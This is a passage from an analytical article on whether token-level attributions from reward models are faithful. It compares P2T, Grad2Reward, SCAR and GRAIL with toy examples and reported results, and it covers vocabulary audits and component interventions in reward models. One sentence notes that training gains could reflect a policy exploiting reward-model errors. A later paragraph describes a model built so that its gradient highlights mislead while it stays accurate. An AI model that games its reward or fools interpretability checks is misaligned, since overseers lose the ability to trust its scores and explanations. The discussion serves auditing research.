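where r is the reward for the whole answer and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. To choose the weights, they run 25 short training trials and keep the pair that earns the highest reward on separate data.

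*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) computes approximate Shapley values for tokens, phrases or sentences and uses them directly as rewards, keeping their signs.

The toy ranker can show how much these choices matter. Suppose it serves as a reward model and the answer is "rail strike ends", with a reward of 4. The gradient attributions are 3, 3 and −1, and the Shapley values are 2, 2.5 and −0.5. With τ at 1, and leaving out the w₂ term and the weight w₁ in Koo and colleagues' formula, the token rewards are:

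| Method | rail | strike | ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2T | 4.86 | 4.86 | 4.29 |
| Grad2Reward | 1.98 | 1.98 | 0.04 |
| Koo and colleagues, with SHAP | 1.46 | 2.41 | 0.12 |
| SCAR | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

"Ends" lowered the score, but only SCAR penalises it.

Multiplying positive shares by a negative reward also reverses the order of credit. Subtracting 8 from every score of the toy ranker changes none of its preferences, so the Bradley–Terry formula fits the human choices equally well. The Shapley values don't change either. But the reward for this answer becomes −4, and the third row becomes −1.46, −2.41 and −0.12, so "strike", which helped most, gets the largest penalty. Koo and colleagues' average test rewards were between about 4 and 7, so this may seldom have happened in their experiments. It could happen often with a reward model whose scores are mostly negative.

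### Are better training results evidence of faithfulness?

Some results support the argument that a method which assigned credit to the wrong tokens would not improve training. P2T did best with the padding token as its baseline. When Wu and colleagues used the end-of-response token instead, accuracy fell to 50.3%, slightly below the 50.6% they got with no attribution within steps. So dividing credit unevenly among the tokens in a step was not enough by itself to produce the gain.

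Grad2Reward offers similar evidence, though its paper misreports it. Zhang, Lu and colleagues also tried two versions that used only the size of the gradient, and wrote that both beat ordinary GRPO. But the GRPO row in that comparison repeats the untrained model's scores. Both versions did worse than the GRPO scores given elsewhere in the paper on two of the four datasets, including HealthBench, where they scored 38.7 and 38.0, compared with 39.5 for GRPO and 44.5 for the full method. The direction of the gradient therefore seems to carry useful information. However, softmax shares depend on the scale of the inputs, so the size-only versions may also have spread the reward over more or fewer tokens than the full method did.

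SCAR's experiments include a useful control that spreads the reward evenly over all tokens. The table shows the average reward on test prompts.

| Task | One reward at the end | Even spread | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

Spreading the reward evenly, which uses no attribution, helped a little on two of the three tasks, but SCAR did much better on all three. These scores come from the reward model used in training, so they could partly reflect exploitation of its errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as an outside judge, rated SCAR's summaries above those from ordinary training 61% of the time.

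Useful highlights aren't necessarily faithful, and a less faithful version is sometimes more useful. Wu and colleagues tried a version of P2T that kept the sign, which matches their definition of influence better. It scored 52.6%, compared with 53.8% for the version that drops the sign. They suspect that the positive and negative terms within a step were out of balance.

Koo and colleagues' results suggest the same thing. On one dataset, judges preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 54.4% of the time when training used LIME, 54.0% when it used SHAP, and 51.4% when it used attention weights. On the other dataset, attention had the highest win rate (61.4%), and SHAP (53.8%) did worse than a single reward at the end of the answer (57.6%). These win rates can't establish whether attention is more faithful for one reward model than for the other.

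Highlights can improve training even when they don't explain a reward model. *GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) measures how sensitive a language model's final answer is to each token of its reasoning, and gives the more sensitive tokens more weight in training. This raised maths accuracy by an average of 3.6 points over GRPO. The tokens of the final answer often got low sensitivity scores, so *GRAIL* gives them the maximum weight regardless. Overriding the scores is sensible when the aim is better training, but not when the scores are meant to be a faithful explanation.

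Cao and colleagues and Koo and colleagues both prove that their token rewards leave the best possible language model unchanged, which also preserves the reward model's errors. In SCAR's case, the best model is unchanged because the token rewards add up to the original reward, so a complete answer earns the same total however the method divides it. A random division with the same total would have this property too. The guarantee limits the long-run harm from an unfaithful highlight, but it also means that only the speed and stability of training can provide evidence about the highlight.

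The training algorithm may also weaken the highlight's effect. In Grad2Reward, a token's update depends on its own reward plus the rewards of all later tokens. For "rail strike ends", these totals are 4, 2.02 and 0.04. The toy ranker ignores word order, so each word keeps the same attribution in "ends rail strike", but "ends" now comes first and its total rises to 4. Counting later rewards makes sense because early tokens influence what the model writes next, but it also means that a token near the start can get plenty of credit even if its own attribution is wrong.

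A more direct test would shuffle the attributions among the tokens of each answer and train again. If the shuffled version did as well, the gain would have come from the pattern of rewards rather than from identifying the tokens that mattered. Wu and colleagues do not report such a test. Even if the real attributions did better, this would show only that they contain some information about which tokens mattered.

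### Scoring every possible one-word answer

An auditor doesn't need highlights for very short answers. Christian and colleagues tested ten open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used each model to score every token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, as a complete answer.

The models differed sharply, even when they came from the same developer. One small model gave some of its highest scores to "LOVE", "felicity" and "wonder", and its lowest to slurs and words for violence. Another model from the same developer gave high scores to "freedom" and "opportunity", and its lowest scores went mostly to fragments of computer code. The two are built on different language models (Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2), which probably explains part of the contrast. Across all ten reward models, the underlying language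 model helped predict which ones agreed, even after allowing for their public leaderboard rankings.

Christian and colleagues then used reward models to score more than 7,000 people, things and concepts that visitors to a website had ranked. Kendall's tau between two reward models averaged 0.55, which means that they ordered roughly 78% of pairs the same way. It averaged only 0.29 between a reward model and the visitors. The visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the reward models ranked them about 6,591st on average. The visitors aren't a representative sample, but a gap this large is a serious warning about the reward models. An auditor who relied on highlights would have noticed it only if they happened to pick an answer that contained those words.

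Like the table of all eight subsets of text A, this kind of audit lists what the model does, so it needs no baseline or rule for dividing a score, and there is no question of whether it is faithful. But it covers only one-word answers to particular prompts. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers, and words can score very differently in combination. In one of the models, "LOVE" scored about 4.6, but "\*\* LOVE \*\*", with the marks for bold type, scored 9.0.

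Christian and colleagues used a search to find that longer answer, with gradients suggesting which tokens to swap. A misleading gradient does little harm because the search runs the reward model on the suggested swaps, and bad ones get low scores. Highlights could likewise suggest which words to change in an audit of long answers. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) describes a suitable check, which is to rewrite one of two answers and test whether the reward model's preference flips.

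### Attribution and intervention inside a reward model

The most direct comparison of attributions with interventions in reward models concerns their internal components. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library released in April 2026, studied two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, with about 695 pairs of answers for each. Both have 32 layers, and each layer has an attention component and a feed-forward component, which makes 64 in all. Apart from a rescaling step before the output, the reward is a sum:

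r = w · h₀ + Σ w · cⱼ + b

Here h₀ is the input embedding at the final token, cⱼ is what component j adds, w is the weight vector that turns the result into a score, and b is a constant. The term w · cⱼ is component j's attribution. In both models, the last layer's feed-forward component had one of the ten largest attributions for nearly every pair.

Nadaf then replaced each component's activity on the preferred answer with its activity on the rejected answer, and measured how much the reward changed. The sizes of the attributions did not predict the sizes of these changes. The mean rank correlation was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. On one Skywork pair, the last feed-forward component had the largest attribution, 5.60, but replacing its activity had almost no effect. Replacing the activity of the first feed-forward component changed the reward by 30.31.

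Nadaf computed these averages from only three pairs per model, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety, rather than all 695, because one full set of interventions took about half an hour. The six correlations ranged from −0.445 to 0.125. Some mismatch is to be expected, because an attribution counts only what a component adds directly to the final sum, while the first layer affects the reward mainly through the layers after it. Nadaf adds that other components can often compensate for the loss of a late one. The attributions correctly describe the sum, but a developer who used them to decide which component to change would often pick the wrong one.

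None of this shows that token highlights fail in the same way, because every component processes every token. The closest token-level evidence comes from other kinds of model. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), which introduced AT2, compares attributions in language models with the effects of removing tokens. It finds that AT2, which learns from such removals, performs about as well as methods that remove tokens many times.

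*Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) shows that gradients can be deliberately made misleading. It combined a sentiment classifier with a second network whose predictions were uniform but whose gradients were large for irrelevant words. The combined model stayed accurate, but its highlights fell on words like "How". This is possible because a function can be steep and still hardly change a score. For example, 0.001 × sin(1,000x) never exceeds 0.001, but its slope reaches 1. A reward model with gradients like these could rank answers well while P2T or Grad2Reward rewarded the wrong tokens. Nothing in ordinary training encourages such an extreme case, but milder versions could arise by accident.

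It is unclear whether anyone has compared token attributions with real replacements in a reward model. The test would be easy for P2T, because its definition of a token's influence already specifies what to measure. Testing a reasoning step of 200 tokens would take 201 runs of the reward model, so 100 steps would take about 20,000. Training with P2T already involves scoring at least 128,000 answers. If the estimates predicted the effects of replacement as poorly as Nadaf's attributions predicted those of the interventions, something other than accurate estimates would have to explain P2T's better results.
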